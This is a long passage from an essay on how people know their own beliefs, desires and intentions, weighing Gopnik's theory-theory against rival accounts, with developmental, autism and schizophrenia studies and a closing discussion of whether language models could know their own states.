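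Russell Hurlburt's experiments are harder for Carruthers to explain. Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random during the day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and he later interviews them about it in detail. Many describe inner speech or images, but some also report definite thoughts with no words, images or other symbols, which Hurlburt calls *unsymbolised thinking*. If these reports are right, people sometimes know exactly what they're thinking without any of the evidence Carruthers says they rely on.

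Carruthers replies that the participants may be interpreting their circumstances. Suppose a woman is looking at a box of cereal in a supermarket when the beep sounds, and she reports that she was wordlessly wondering whether to buy it. Anyone watching her might have said the same. Her mind-reading system could have produced that interpretation immediately after the beep, so that she seems to remember a thought she only inferred.

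This works well for the cereal, but less well for another of Hurlburt's cases, in which a woman was wondering whether the friend giving her a lift that afternoon would bring his car or his truck. Someone watching her couldn't have guessed that. Carruthers could say that she had pictured the truck a moment earlier and forgotten it, or that an image was too faint for her to notice. Either is possible, but if he can always appeal to images that people don't report, it's hard to see what report could count against his view.

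It is also hard to check whether the woman was right. Hurlburt and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interviewed another woman, whom they called Melanie, at length about what she had been experiencing at each beep. By the end, Hurlburt was still optimistic about the accuracy of such reports and Schwitzgebel still pessimistic.

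## What else could explain first-person authority?

A man asks his wife whether she thinks it will rain, and she says she does. On Gopnik's account, she answered by applying a theory of mind to herself, too fast to notice. Carruthers would say that she interpreted words or images passing through her head. Both can point to cases in which adults seem to work out their own attitudes like this, but it doesn't follow that she did so here. Philosophers have described several other ways she could have got her answer.

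These rival accounts matter because Gopnik's argument is an inference to the best explanation. If another account explains how the woman knows what she thinks, and also explains the three-year-olds who say "pencils", Gopnik's conclusion loses much of its support.

### Copying a belief

Nichols and Stich offer the simplest alternative. They picture the mind as a set of boxes, with everything a person believes in a "Belief Box" and everything she wants in a "Desire Box". (To say that something is in the Belief Box means only that it has the causes and effects that beliefs have, not that it is in a particular place in the brain.) The woman's Belief Box contains a representation with the content *it will rain*. The monitoring mechanism copies this, inserts the copy into the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the Belief Box. She now believes that she believes it will rain.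 The same mechanism, or others like it, would handle desires, intentions and imaginings. None of this requires a theory of mind, because the mechanism can copy a representation without interpreting it.

Nichols and Stich reached this view by asking what evidence people would use if they applied a theory of mind to themselves. They found a problem with each answer they considered.

One answer is the "crazy version", in which people have only the ordinary kind of evidence about themselves. It can't explain reports of silent thinking. In an experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, people saw two letters, such as R and P, and said whether the letters were in alphabetical order. Afterwards they reported running through strings of letters in their heads, and their response times were related to the number of letters they reported. They couldn't have learned which letters those were from their own behavior.

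A second answer adds a private signal, such as Gopnik's "Cartesian buzz", which Nichols and Stich find too mysterious to evaluate.

The remaining answer is that the theory has access to the contents of the boxes themselves. But then the theory would be unnecessary, because a process that can already find *it will rain* in the Belief Box can produce "I believe that it will rain" without any generalisations about minds.

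This is a good objection to Gopnik's own version of the theory theory, because she says so little about the evidence, but it is less convincing against theory theories in general. Carruthers's view doesn't fit any of the three descriptions very well, since inner speech and images are private and specific but aren't themselves beliefs or desires.

A theory theorist can also ask what the label "I believe" means to a small child who doesn't understand what beliefs are. Nichols and Stich say that if the early labels don't yet mean *believe*, we can replace the word with a technical term such as "bel", which comes to mean *believe* as the child's theory of mind develops. This seems reasonable, but it concedes quite a lot to Gopnik. She would be right that children acquire the concept of belief by developing a theory, and wrong only about how they come to apply it to themselves.

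Nichols and Stich think that in the deceptive-box task, the answer from the child's immature theory of mind usually overrides her faint but correct memory. But they admit that their account doesn't specify which will prevail. It would have been just as compatible with children getting the self question right, which is partly why the children's errors don't refute it.

Gopnik also argued that children can be wrong about their *present* states. A three-year-old who has squeezed the sponge that looks like a rock will say that it looks like a sponge. To an adult, it still looks like a rock. If it looks like a rock to the child too, she is wrong about how something looks to her at that moment.

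Nichols and Stich take this argument seriously. Their answer is that the child may not be consulting her experience at all. She may be using a rule of thumb, that if something is a sponge then it looks like a sponge. They suggest showing children a plain yellow sponge, the fake rock and a piece of granite, and asking which two look most alike. If a child chose the fake rock and the granite, we would know that she can tell how things look and had probably misunderstood the original question. But she might only be comparing the objects, without any thought about her own experience. (How something looks to a person is also a perceptual state, which is at the edge of what Gopnik's thesis covers.)

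### Recognising a belief by how it feels

Alvin Goldman, whose article appeared beside Gopnik's in 1993, started from sensations. Someone with a headache recognises it by how it feels, so she doesn't need a theory to classify it. Goldman suggested, more tentatively, that people might recognise beliefs and desires the same way. Doubt, surprise and disappointment are about something, as beliefs and desires are, and they all seem to feel like something too.

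Goldman argued that the mind must classify its states by some property they have in themselves at the time, because introspection can't easily reveal what a desire would make someone do. A feeling is the obvious candidate. On this view, the woman's thought that it will rain has the feel of a belief, which differs from the feel of a hope or a fear.

That feel is hard to describe. Nichols and Stich say that believing 17 is prime feels no different to them from believing 19 is, and that neither feels like much at all. They also point out that Goldman's proposal could mean two things. If only the kind of state has a feel, the woman can tell that she has a belief and not a hope, but not that it is about rain. If the content has a feel as well, there must be a different feel for everything she could believe.

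Goldman took an argument for the second reading from the philosopher Keith Gunderson. If a man overhears someone say "I'm off to the bank," he may wonder whether the speaker means to fish or to deposit money. But if he says it himself, he doesn't have to ask which he meant. That's true, but it shows only that people have *some* way of knowing what they mean. The monitoring mechanism would explain that knowledge just as well, by copying a representation that is already about money.

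In *Simulating Minds* (2006), Goldman gave up the idea that we recognise our mental states by how they feel. He proposed that the mind recognises the kind of state from properties of the brain activity involved, and reuses the state's content rather than recognising it. This is much like the proposal of a monitoring mechanism, with more detail about the mechanism's input.

Neither version easily explains the deceptive-box task. If a child's belief that there are sweets in the tube feels like a belief while it lasts, she should be able to remember it a few seconds later. Nothing in the account suggests that a past belief would be harder to recall than a past pretence, so Goldman has to attribute the children's errors to memory or the wording of the question. A theory theorist can also accept that some states have a feel and treat it as evidence, much as Gopnik treats the buzz. A headache isn't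 about anything, so recognising one may be a poor guide to how people know what they believe.

### Looking at the sky

When the husband asks his question, the woman will probably look out of the window. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone who wants to know whether he thinks there will be a third world war looks at the world rather than into his mind, and considers the same things he would to decide whether there *will* be one. Philosophers call this *transparency*, the idea that one answers "do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true. Robert Gordon calls moving from the question about belief to the question about the world an "ascent routine".

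Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), expresses the idea as a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Byrne points out that the woman can follow the rule only if she takes it that it will rain, and in that case she does believe it. She is therefore right about what she believes even if the day turns out dry. This is so even though the rule looks like a bad inference, since the fact that it will rain is no evidence that anybody believes it will. Her husband would often be wrong if he applied the same rule to her and reasoned "it will rain, so she believes that it will rain". So transparency gives her a kind of privileged access without an inner eye or a special mechanism.

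It could also explain the children's mistakes. Suppose a three-year-old treats every question about what someone thinks as a question about the world. She will be right about what she thinks now, but she will say "pencils" when asked what she *thought* or what Nicky will think. She remembers her pretence about the orange juice because saying what is really in the glass wouldn't answer a question about what she pretended.

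Gopnik could accept much of this. A child who uses the routine for Nicky and for her own past doesn't understand that beliefs can be false, and she may stop using it in those cases when she acquires a better theory. But she would then need the theory to know when the routine won't work. That is no reason to think adults stop using it for their own present beliefs, where it works very well.

Past beliefs are harder to report, even for adults. If the husband asks in the evening whether his wife had expected rain, she can no longer answer by looking at the sky. She has to remember, or imagine how things looked that morning and work out what she would have concluded.

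Desires don't fit well either. Goldman asked which question about the world would tell someone whether she *hopes* her team won yesterday. Asking whether it won would tell her only what she believes. Byrne proposes that people learn what they want by considering what would be desirable. A woman may well find out that she wants lemonade by thinking how good it would taste. But she can think it highly desirable to see the dentist without wanting to go, or want a cigarette while seeing nothing good about smoking one. Intentions raise a similar difficulty, since a person may expect to lose his temper at a meeting without intending to.

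Nichols and Stich add that some questions about one's own mind, such as "What are you thinking about?" and "How did you figure that out?", have no counterpart about the world, so they reject transparency as a general theory. They seem right to do so, but people may know different kinds of mental states in different ways, and transparency could still be correct for present beliefs.

A theory theorist has a better reply, which is that the woman may be forming a new opinion when she looks at the sky instead of reporting one she already had. The difference hardly matters with the weather, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. A man who considers the evidence may sincerely conclude that women make equally good surgeons, yet always ask for a male surgeon. The routine gives him his conclusion, but his behaviour may be better evidence of what he has believed all along.

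### Could a rational person be blind to her own beliefs?

The accounts so far treat having a belief and knowing that one has it as separate, with some process leading from the first to the second. Sydney Shoemaker denied that they are fully separate. In *The First-Person Perspective and Other Essays* (1996), he asks whether someone could be *self-blind*. A self-blind person would be intelligent and rational and have the concept of belief, but could learn what he believed only as an outsider could. If people detect their beliefs with something like an inner sense, self-blindness ought to be possible, as ordinary blindness is.

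Shoemaker argues that self-blindness isn't possible, using a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. It sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though both halves of the sentence could be true. A rational self-blind man would recognise this and avoid saying such things. If someone asked him whether he believed it would rain, he would see that he should say yes whenever he was prepared to say that it would rain. In time he would say "I believe it will rain" in the same circumstances as other people, and act accordingly. Shoemaker concludes that we would have no good reason to deny that he knew what he believed, so he wouldn't be self-blind.

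If this is correct, for a rational person with the concept of belief, believing that it will rain involves being able to know that they believe it, so the woman doesn't need a separate process to detect her belief.

But a person could behave as if he knew his beliefs without knowing them. Even if the man does know them, he seems to have learned what they are by the transparency method. In that case, Shoemaker may have shown that any rational person has a good way of finding out what he believes, not that believing something and knowing that one believes it are inseparable.

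The deceptive-box task can't refute Shoemaker, because his claim is about rational people who have the concept of belief, and about beliefs they still hold. A three-year-old who says "pencils" may lack the concept, and she is describing a belief she no longer holds. A theory theorist might do better to argue that the self-blind man supports the theory. He works out what to say by considering how people use the word "believe" and what they would think of him if he used it oddly. That sounds like applying a theory of mind, at least until he can do it without thinking, like Dick in Sellars's story.

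### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran argues that philosophers have put too much emphasis on discovery. When the woman says that she thinks it will rain, she is making up her mind about the weather, not observing herself. Her answer commits her to that view, so if she then leaves her umbrella at home, her husband can ask her why. It would be strange for her to reply that she was only reporting what was in her mind.

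Moran compares this with what can happen in therapy. A woman may accept, on excellent evidence from her therapist, that she is angry with her dead father for abandoning her, and she may be right. But if she sees nothing in what he did to be angry about, she can only describe her anger as someone else might. She can't *express* it by saying what she thinks of him. Moran would say she has self-knowledge but lacks the ordinary kind of first-person authority.

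Moran goes beyond Evans's observation. A person might treat looking at the sky as a technique for finding out what she believes, like reading her own diary. Moran asks why she is entitled to assume that her answer about the sky also tells her what she believes. He answers that her belief is up to her, in the sense that it depends on what she takes the reasons to be.

Gopnik's experiments have little bearing on Moran's account. A child can make up her mind about what is in the tube now, but not about what she *thought* was in it a minute ago, so Moran has no reason to expect her to have special authority about that earlier belief. Choice blindness isn't much of a threat to his account either, because someone who defends an opinion that an experimenter has secretly attributed to him may be making up his mind as he talks.

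However, the account doesn't explain how people know they are thirsty, since they don't decide to be. It also doesn't explain how the woman knows, without reconsidering the question, that she believes Paris is in France. And a theory theorist can reply that people don't always come to believe what they conclude. A man may conclude from accident statistics that flying is safe, then spend the flight convinced that he is about to die. To know that he doesn't believe his conclusion, he has to notice how he feels and what he does.

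Moran and Gopnik are to some extent answering different questions. Moran asks why people are in a special position to speak for their own beliefs, while Gopnik asks what happens in their minds when they report them. Moran could be right even if Gopnik is right about that process.

### Do autism and schizophrenia show two systems?

If people have a separate monitoring mechanism, illness or injury should sometimes damage it and leave theory of mind intact, and sometimes do the opposite. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a *double dissociation*. Nichols and Stich think autism and schizophrenia provide one. They argue that in autism theory of mind works badly but the monitoring mechanism works normally, and that some symptoms of schizophrenia show the reverse.

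The idea that autism involves a damaged theory of mind goes back to a 1985 experiment by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith. They gave a false-belief test to autistic children, aged about twelve on average, who tended to answer as three-year-olds do. Children with Down's syndrome did well. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Consciousness*, Frith and Happé (1999) concluded, as a theory theorist would expect, that autistic people may know as little about their own minds as about other people's.

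Some of the evidence for this came from Hurlburt's beeper. He, Happé and Frith gave it to three adults with Asperger's syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic people with roughly normal or higher IQs. The researchers expected all three to struggle to describe their inner experience, but only one did. One of the others, Robert, reported that while trying to figure out why a new key didn't work, he had pictured the lock from the inside, with the key pushing its levers along.

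Nichols and Stich see this as evidence for their mechanism, but it's a weak test. All three adults could pass simple theory-of-mind tests, so none of them lacked a theory to apply to himself. And Peter, the man who couldn't do the beeper task, had the least advanced understanding of mental states. With so few people this may be a coincidence, but it is what Gopnik would predict. (Nichols and Stich reply that Peter could still discuss his current experience in interviews.)

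They have a better case against another argument for the theory theory. Baron-Cohen showed autistic children fake chocolate made of plastic. If the children had trouble knowing their own experiences, they should have been wrong about how it looked. They correctly said it looked like chocolate, but they also said it really was chocolate, and some kept trying to eat it until the experimenter took it out of their mouths. Typical three-year-olds make the opposite mistake about the sponge. The autistic children's error doesn't seem to have come from ignorance of how things looked to them.

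Williams and Happé (2009), in *'What did I say?' versus 'What did I think?'*, obtained a result that fits neither side's view. They worried that a child could pass the self question by remembering that she had *said* "Smarties", without considering what she had believed. So they designed a task in which she didn't have to say anything. The experimenter pretended to have cut his finger and asked the child to fetch him a plaster. She opened a plasters box and found birthday candles. By choosing that box, she had shown that she believed it held plasters, without saying so.

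Only 27 of the 52 autistic children were right about what they themselves had thought, while 36 were right about what their teacher would think. We would expect the opposite if their monitoring mechanism was intact and their theory of mind damaged. Nichols and Stich could again attribute the errors to weak memory, since the question about the children's own thoughts concerned a past belief. But the result is also a problem for a theory theorist who expects both questions to be equally hard. Williams and Happé suggest that autistic children may learn rules about beliefs by watching what people do, and that they have more opportunity to watch others than themselves.

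This may not be a peculiarity of autism, as the numbers of children who got just one question right suggest:

| Group | Number of children | Right only about the teacher | Right only about themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autism | 52 | 11 | 2 |
| Developmental disability without autism | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Typical development | 41 | 7 | 2 |

The difference between the questions was statistically significant only for the autistic children. But 21% of them were right only about the teacher, compared with 17% of the typically developing children, and the study included fewer typically developing children. The two groups may not differ in this respect.

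Two of Williams and Happé's other predictions failed. Typically developing children did significantly worse on the new self question than on the standard one about Smarties, though Williams and Happé had expected them to do equally well on both. They had expected autistic children to do worse on the new question, but those children didn't do significantly worse, though only 19 of them took both tests. So having said "Smarties" aloud seems to help typically developing children too, and the standard task may make young children look better at knowing their past beliefs than they are.

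Another study, Williams and Happé's *Representing intentions in self and other*, found that autistic participants were less likely than others to recognise that their own knee-jerk reflex was unintentional. People who did better on this task also did better on false-belief tests, regardless of age and verbal ability, and this was also true of typically developing children. A theory theorist would predict this link. But calling a movement unintentional is a claim about its cause, and Nichols and Stich agree that people need a theory to make such claims.

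It is also unclear how much autism impairs theory of mind. *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults* (2024) reports that autistic adults made significantly fewer mistakes than the comparison group when judging perspectives and beliefs, though they may have used slightly different strategies. If many autistic adults have a theory of mind that works well, their self-knowledge can't show that people can know their own minds without one.

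Some people with schizophrenia feel that they don't control their own actions or thoughts. One patient said that his hand picked up a pen without his controlling it, as if he were a puppet on strings. Christopher Frith suggested that such patients can't monitor their own intentions. In his experiments with a simple joystick game, they corrected their mistakes normally when they could see what they were doing, but often failed to when they couldn't. He later attributed the problem to impaired theory of mind, but then he and Rhiannon Corcoran found that patients with these symptoms answered theory-of-mind questions quite well.

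Nichols and Stich conclude that the patients' theory of mind is intact and their monitoring mechanism is damaged. They add that two of four patients with schizophrenia in an earlier beeper study couldn't describe their inner experience while they had symptoms. But someone might fail at a demanding interview during a psychotic episode for many reasons. And the joystick game tests whether people can keep track of their movements, which is different from knowing what they believe.

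The patients' own reports are a further problem for this interpretation. One said he had been thinking about his mother when a "phrenological vacuum extractor" sucked the thoughts out of his mind. He knew what he had been thinking about but was wrong about what had happened to the thoughts, which is a mistake about causes.

Carruthers argues in his 2009 article that neither condition shows the dissociation that Nichols and Stich need. Critics replied that he had dismissed the clinical evidence too soon. A clearer case would be a patient who thinks rationally and understands other people well, but has to watch whether she picks up an umbrella to find out whether she believes it will rain. Nichols and Stich don't describe anyone like this. Such a patient would be the self-blind person that Shoemaker thought impossible. She would also count against Gopnik, unless she had lost only the private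 evidence to which people normally apply their theory of mind.

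## Do we know our own intentions in a special way?

A man at a dinner party looks at his watch and says, "I'm going to leave." He seems to have made a decision and announced it. On Gopnik's account, he has applied a theory of mind to himself and concluded that he intends to leave. That seems wrong, because a moment earlier he may have had no intention of leaving for him to detect.

Another guest might say, "I'm going to be sick." He is making a prediction, and his evidence is how his stomach feels. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished the two statements by how each speaker would answer the question "Why?". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement about one's own future expresses an intention if asking "Why?" about it is asking for a reason for acting. The first man can answer that he has an early start tomorrow, while the second can only give a cause,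 such as the oysters he ate.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) separates three senses of "intention". The man may intend to catch the last train, which is a plan for later. He may put on his coat with the intention of leaving, which is his purpose in doing it. He may also put on his coat intentionally, not by accident. He could know one of these directly but have to work out another.

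### The list and the basket

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. People can also know about unintentional movements this way. Someone whose leg jerks as he falls asleep knows without looking that it moved, but he has to find out why. When he acts intentionally, he also knows why. Anscombe didn't claim that he knows everything about his action. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that the plank belongs to his neighbour.

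She called this *practical knowledge* and compared it to a shopping list. Suppose a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. A statement of intention is like the shopper's list. If a man says he is going to leave and is still in the hall an hour later, he can correct the mistake by leaving, while a guest who predicted that he would leave can only admit to being wrong.

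The comparison explains why "I'm going to leave" doesn't sound like a report. It is less clear that the comparison explains how anyone *knows* what he is doing, since a shopper can't tell from his list that there is butter in his basket. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn, so he has a false belief about what he is doing.

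Anscombe could reply that he isn't intentionally walking home by the longer route, so he isn't doing anything intentionally without knowing it. Davidson gives a case that is harder for her. A man presses hard on his pen, trying to make ten legible carbon copies, but doesn't know whether the tenth is coming out. If it is, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Frey (2016), in *Action, Practical Knowledge, and the Good*, notes that many critics think such failures are common. Such failures matter because Anscombe thought that practical knowledge is part of what makes an action intentional, as Kirley (2022) explains in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*.

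In *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, Campbell defends Anscombe by proposing that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief. This fits her shopping list example well, but Campbell has to give up the view, held by most philosophers, that knowing something requires believing it.

In 2009 the philosopher Sarah Paul proposed a simpler account, in which people *infer* what they are doing. The man at the party knows that he intends to leave and that he usually manages to leave places when he intends to, so he concludes that he is leaving. He does this so easily that he doesn't notice the inference. Paul's account explains why the man with the carbon paper is unsure, since he has no record of success with tenth copies.

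This supports Gopnik less than it seems to, because the inference starts from the man's knowledge of his own intention. Paul thinks people normally get that knowledge by deciding, not by looking for evidence about themselves. So one can accept her account of how people know their *actions* and still reject Gopnik's account of how they know their *intentions*.

### Which one did you mean to hit?

Gopnik's own evidence concerned intentions that children had already acted on or given up. She and Slaughter found that three-year-olds reported past intentions only slightly better than past beliefs. Earlier experiments had seemed to show the opposite. In 1980 Thomas Shultz and his colleagues had children reach for an object while wearing lenses that shifted their view sideways, so that they touched the wrong one. Even children of three and four could say they hadn't meant to.

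Janet Astington and Josef Perner objected that a child could give this answer without understanding intentions, just by noticing that she wanted one thing and got another. Desires and intentions usually go together, but they aren't the same. In *Understanding Intention in normal development and in autism*, Phillips, Baron-Cohen and Rutter (1998) give the example of a man who wants carrots and intends to grow them. A gift of carrots from a neighbour would satisfy his desire but wouldn't fulfil his intention.

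Phillips and her colleagues tried to separate the two with a game of shooting at coloured cans, some of which had sweets or raisins inside. The child chose a colour, the experimenter put a card of that colour in front of her as a reminder, and the child fired. The experimenter secretly controlled which can fell, so the child might hit her chosen can and find it empty, or hit another can and win a prize. The experimenter then asked which of two colours the child had meant to shoot.

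The table shows the average number of correct answers out of four, where guessing would give two. There were 23 children in each group.

| Outcome | Four-year-olds | Five-year-olds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen can, prize | 3.87 | 3.96 |
| Chosen can, no prize | 2.83 | 3.74 |
| Wrong can, prize | 3.35 | 3.78 |
| Wrong can, no prize | 3.43 | 3.96 |

When four-year-olds hit the can they were aiming for, they were wrong about which one they had meant to hit only about 3% of the time if it held a prize, but 29% of the time if it was empty. Phillips and colleagues suggest that some children who found an empty can named the other colour because they hoped to get that can too, so these errors may not be mistakes about intention. The errors after a miss are better evidence of such mistakes. About 15% of the time, four-year-olds who missed said they had meant to hit the can that fell, even though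 the card in front of them showed otherwise. Like the three-year-olds with the pencils, they described an earlier state of mind as if it had matched what they later found out.

Still, four-year-olds were usually right, and they could have got the answer from the card. The game also doesn't fully separate intention from desire. A child who aims at the red can wants to hit it as well as win a prize, and remembering that she wanted to hit it would be enough to answer correctly. Phillips and colleagues report that only 17% of four-year-olds passed the intention test, while 77% passed tests of false belief. But given the averages in the table, the pass mark for intention must have been very demanding, so the gap is poor evidence that intentions are harder to understand than beliefs.

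Atance and O'Neill (2004), in *Acting and Planning on the Basis of a False Belief*, asked 63 three-year-olds why they had just done something. Each child said that a crayon box contained crayons and, at the experimenter's suggestion, fetched paper to draw on. The box turned out to hold candles. The experimenter asked what the child had thought was in the box, and then why the child had fetched the paper. In a second trial, the child fetched a cup for juice, and the juice carton turned out to contain sand.

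Children were right about their earlier belief half the time. When they were right, 65% of their explanations made sense, compared with only 19% when they were wrong. When wrong, they were also more likely to say nothing, or something like "because there was sand in there". An explanation could make sense without mentioning a false belief, so "for drawing" and "because I wanted a drink" both counted.

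This is quite good evidence for Gopnik. If children had direct access to their purposes, they should be able to remember that they wanted to draw, whatever they now say about the box. A child who has to work out her purpose couldn't explain why she fetched the paper, because people don't fetch paper to draw with candles. But a child who has forgotten her belief may also have forgotten the plan that depended on it, so forgetting could explain the result too. The wording may also have contributed, because only the children who misreported their earlier belief heard "Why did you go get the paper *then*?", which can sound like a challenge. Atance and O'Neill ruled out several other explanations in further experiments. In one, children planned the action as well as carrying it out, and those who couldn't recall their false belief still couldn't explain what they had done.

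Phillips and colleagues also tested 24 autistic children and teenagers, who claimed that a miss was intentional more often than a comparison group with similar language ability. When the wrong can held a prize, the autistic group averaged 2.67 out of four and the comparison group 3.88. The autistic group may have had trouble understanding intentions, or they may have kept a poor record of their own intentions, in which case they should have no difficulty judging what *someone else* had meant to do. Williams and Happé's study of autism and intention, which included the knee-jerk test, looked at both kinds of judgement. According to a summary from the University of Kent, autistic participants were worse than others at recognising mistaken actions as unintended, both their own and another person's. Their scores were related to their theory of mind. This supports Gopnik but, as with the knee-jerk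 test, only for judgements that are partly about causes.

### Feeling that you did it

Wegner and Wheatley argue in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) that adults can also be wrong about whether they meant something to happen. In their example, you look at a tree on a windless day and think that a branch is about to move, and then it does. If this happened several times, you would start to feel that you were moving the branch. They propose that people get the feeling of willing their own actions in the same way. As Nahmias (2005) describes the theory, people unconsciously infer that a thought caused an action if the thought came just before the action and matched it, and there was no other obvious cause.

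To test this, Wegner and Wheatley had 51 students each move a computer mouse with a partner who secretly worked for the experimenters. Both rested their fingertips on a board attached to the mouse and slowly moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys. Every 30 seconds or so, they heard music and had to stop. The student then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). Students also heard words through headphones, which they took to be a distraction.

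On four trials, the partner followed secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard "swan" 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students rated these forced stops at 52 on average, and the ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than at the other times. When the partner let the student choose where to stop, the average was 56.

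Wegner and Wheatley conclude that people can feel they have willed an action that someone else performed. But the evidence for the timing effect is thin. The partner couldn't always force the stop, so only 27 to 40 ratings were usable at each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four timings. The students also had their fingers on the board and were trying to stop at about that moment, so they may have felt, correctly, that they had taken part in a joint action. And a rating of 52 doesn't show much confidence that they had intended the stop, especially since they rated stops they were free to choose at only 56.

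Knoblich and Repp (2009) call Wegner's account "a bit pessimistic" about whether people have mechanisms for accurately detecting what they have caused. The students were in an unusual situation where it was hard to tell their own movements from their partner's. In ordinary life, someone who reaches for a cup can compare what she planned with what she sees and feels her hand do.

Even if Wegner and Wheatley are right, feeling that you caused something is different from knowing what you intend. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that people who watched someone shoot basketballs were more likely to feel they had influenced his success if they had first pictured him succeeding. They were wrong about the effect of their thoughts, but that is no reason to think they were wrong about what they had pictured or wanted.

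Wegner and Wheatley also describe an experiment in which researchers magnetically stimulated people's brains while they chose which index finger to move. The stimulation made them favour one hand, but they still felt that they were choosing freely. They didn't know why they had chosen the left finger, say, but there is no sign that they were wrong about *which* finger they had chosen. (Researchers have since tested whether language models can tell an output they intended from one that someone else planted.)

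### A decision just made

Gopnik's account explains fairly well how people know their earlier intentions, their motives, and whether they meant something to happen. People have to reconstruct these from memory or work out what caused what. The account is much worse at explaining how people know what they have just decided.

Suppose the man at the party is wondering whether to leave. He thinks about the last train, his early start and how tired he is, which are reasons for leaving rather than evidence about his mind. Once he has decided, he can say what he intends without having observed himself. A psychologist who had watched him all evening might have predicted his decision, but he didn't need the prediction to make it. Moran makes much the same point about beliefs.

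A theory theorist can reply that the man might be wrong about having decided. He may have said "right, I'm off" to himself and taken the words for a decision. Carruthers thinks that people always have to interpret such words, even when the decision is their own. The reply is more convincing for some decisions than for others. If a smoker announces every January that he is going to give up, his wife may doubt that he has decided to, and his behaviour in February is better evidence than his announcement. Anscombe's comparison assumes that the shopper is using his list. If it stays in his pocket while he buys whatever he fancies, buying margarine isn't a mistake in carrying out his plan, because the list wasn't his plan. A person may have to find out whether a decision is really guiding what he does, just as other people have to.

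But the smoker's case is unusual because he has failed so often. The man at the party has no such history and can start looking for his coat as soon as he decides.

Gopnik could also point out that expressing an intention isn't the same as knowing that one has it. A three-year-old who says "I'm going to draw a house" tells us what she intends, but she may not yet understand what an intention is. This seems right, and it would explain why a child can announce her plans long before she can reliably report them afterwards. The distinction helps Gopnik less with adults. A man who has decided to leave and understands what an intention is can go straight from "I'll leave" to "I intend to leave", much as Byrne thinks people go from "it will rain" to "I believe that it will rain". Like Sellars's Dick, he needs no evidence about his own behaviour.

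## What does the argument imply for comparing humans and machines?

If someone asks a language model (a program trained to predict text) how sure it is of an answer, it will usually give a fluent reply about itself. Many people dismiss such replies because the program has only learned how humans talk about their minds. But on Gopnik's account, people also describe their own beliefs and desires by applying a theory they have learned. Her argument therefore removes one common reason for denying that machines could know their own states. It doesn't show that machines are in the same position as people, because it doesn't show that they have any beliefs or desires to know about.

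### Being about something and being known

Philosophers were already arguing about machine minds when Gopnik wrote. In 1990 John Searle claimed that a state is really about something only if it could in principle become conscious. On this view, a plant that turns towards the window wants light only as a figure of speech. Searle's reason was that people always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who has never heard of H2O can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, and Searle thought that only a link to consciousness could make his desire a desire for water rather than for H2O.

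Gopnik discussed this claim in *How we know our minds*. She took Searle to mean that people know directly what their own mental states are about, and she denied that they do. In a commentary on the paper, the psychologists Philip Zelazo and Douglas Frye objected that she had misread Searle, who had said what makes a state be about something but not how anyone knows that it is.

They seem to be right. Searle didn't believe that people perceive their conscious states by looking inward, and he thought their knowledge of those states was rather imperfect, so he and Gopnik could both be correct. Perhaps a child's belief that there are pencils in the tube has to be accessible to consciousness to count as a belief, but she still needs a theory to find out that she has it.

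Zelazo and Frye thought that a three-year-old is directly aware of *what* she thinks, namely that there are pencils in the tube, but doesn't understand that this is only a thought and that the world might be different. The same distinction applies to machines. A language model that answers "France" when someone asks where Paris is may have some internal state about Paris without being able to represent that it is in that state.

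Searle argued separately, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that a program is defined purely by the form of its symbols, so running it can't by itself give anything a mind. He could follow the steps of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of Chinese. But he didn't think that only brains could be conscious. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he rejected the view that being made of transistors prevents a computer from being conscious. He thought it would need whatever causal powers brains have that produce consciousness. So his objection to crediting a computer with beliefs didn't depend on whether it had direct access to them.

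### A believer who feels nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers took nearly the opposite view from Searle's. He wrote *Self-Ascription Without Qualia* (1993) in reply to Goldman's companion article, not Gopnik's. In it, he imagines Zombie Dave, an exact physical copy of himself who has no *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way a headache hurts.

If someone tells Zombie Dave that a basketball game is starting across town in half an hour, he heads for his driveway. The obvious explanation is that he wants to see the game and believes his car is in the driveway. Chalmers therefore thinks Zombie Dave has beliefs, although they don't feel like anything.

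Chalmers also has an argument for readers who don't accept that. Zombie Dave, like the real Chalmers, says he thinks Bob Dylan makes good music. Zombie Dave has no feelings, so something other than how the belief feels must explain how he comes to say this. Since the two are physically identical, the same explanation should work for Chalmers. So people don't need feelings to work out what they believe, contrary to Goldman's suggestion. Chalmers leaves open whether Zombie Dave reasons from evidence or simply ends up in the right state, which is roughly the choice between Gopnik's theory and a monitoring mechanism.

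If this is correct, a machine's lack of conscious experience wouldn't prevent it from reporting its beliefs. But Zombie Dave also says that he has headaches, and Chalmers accepts that feelings play no primary role even in how people report their feelings. Many people will find that harder to believe than Goldman's suggestion. An editorial comment beside Gopnik's reply rejected the idea of beliefs without experience, on the grounds that purely functional "beliefs" "can be had by coat hangers, too".

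The argument also doesn't transfer easily to language models. Chalmers stipulates that Zombie Dave has the same surroundings and history as he does, to rule out the objection that the zombie's beliefs have no connection to the world. A language model doesn't have Chalmers's brain or his history with cars and basketball.

### Reports don't create the states they describe

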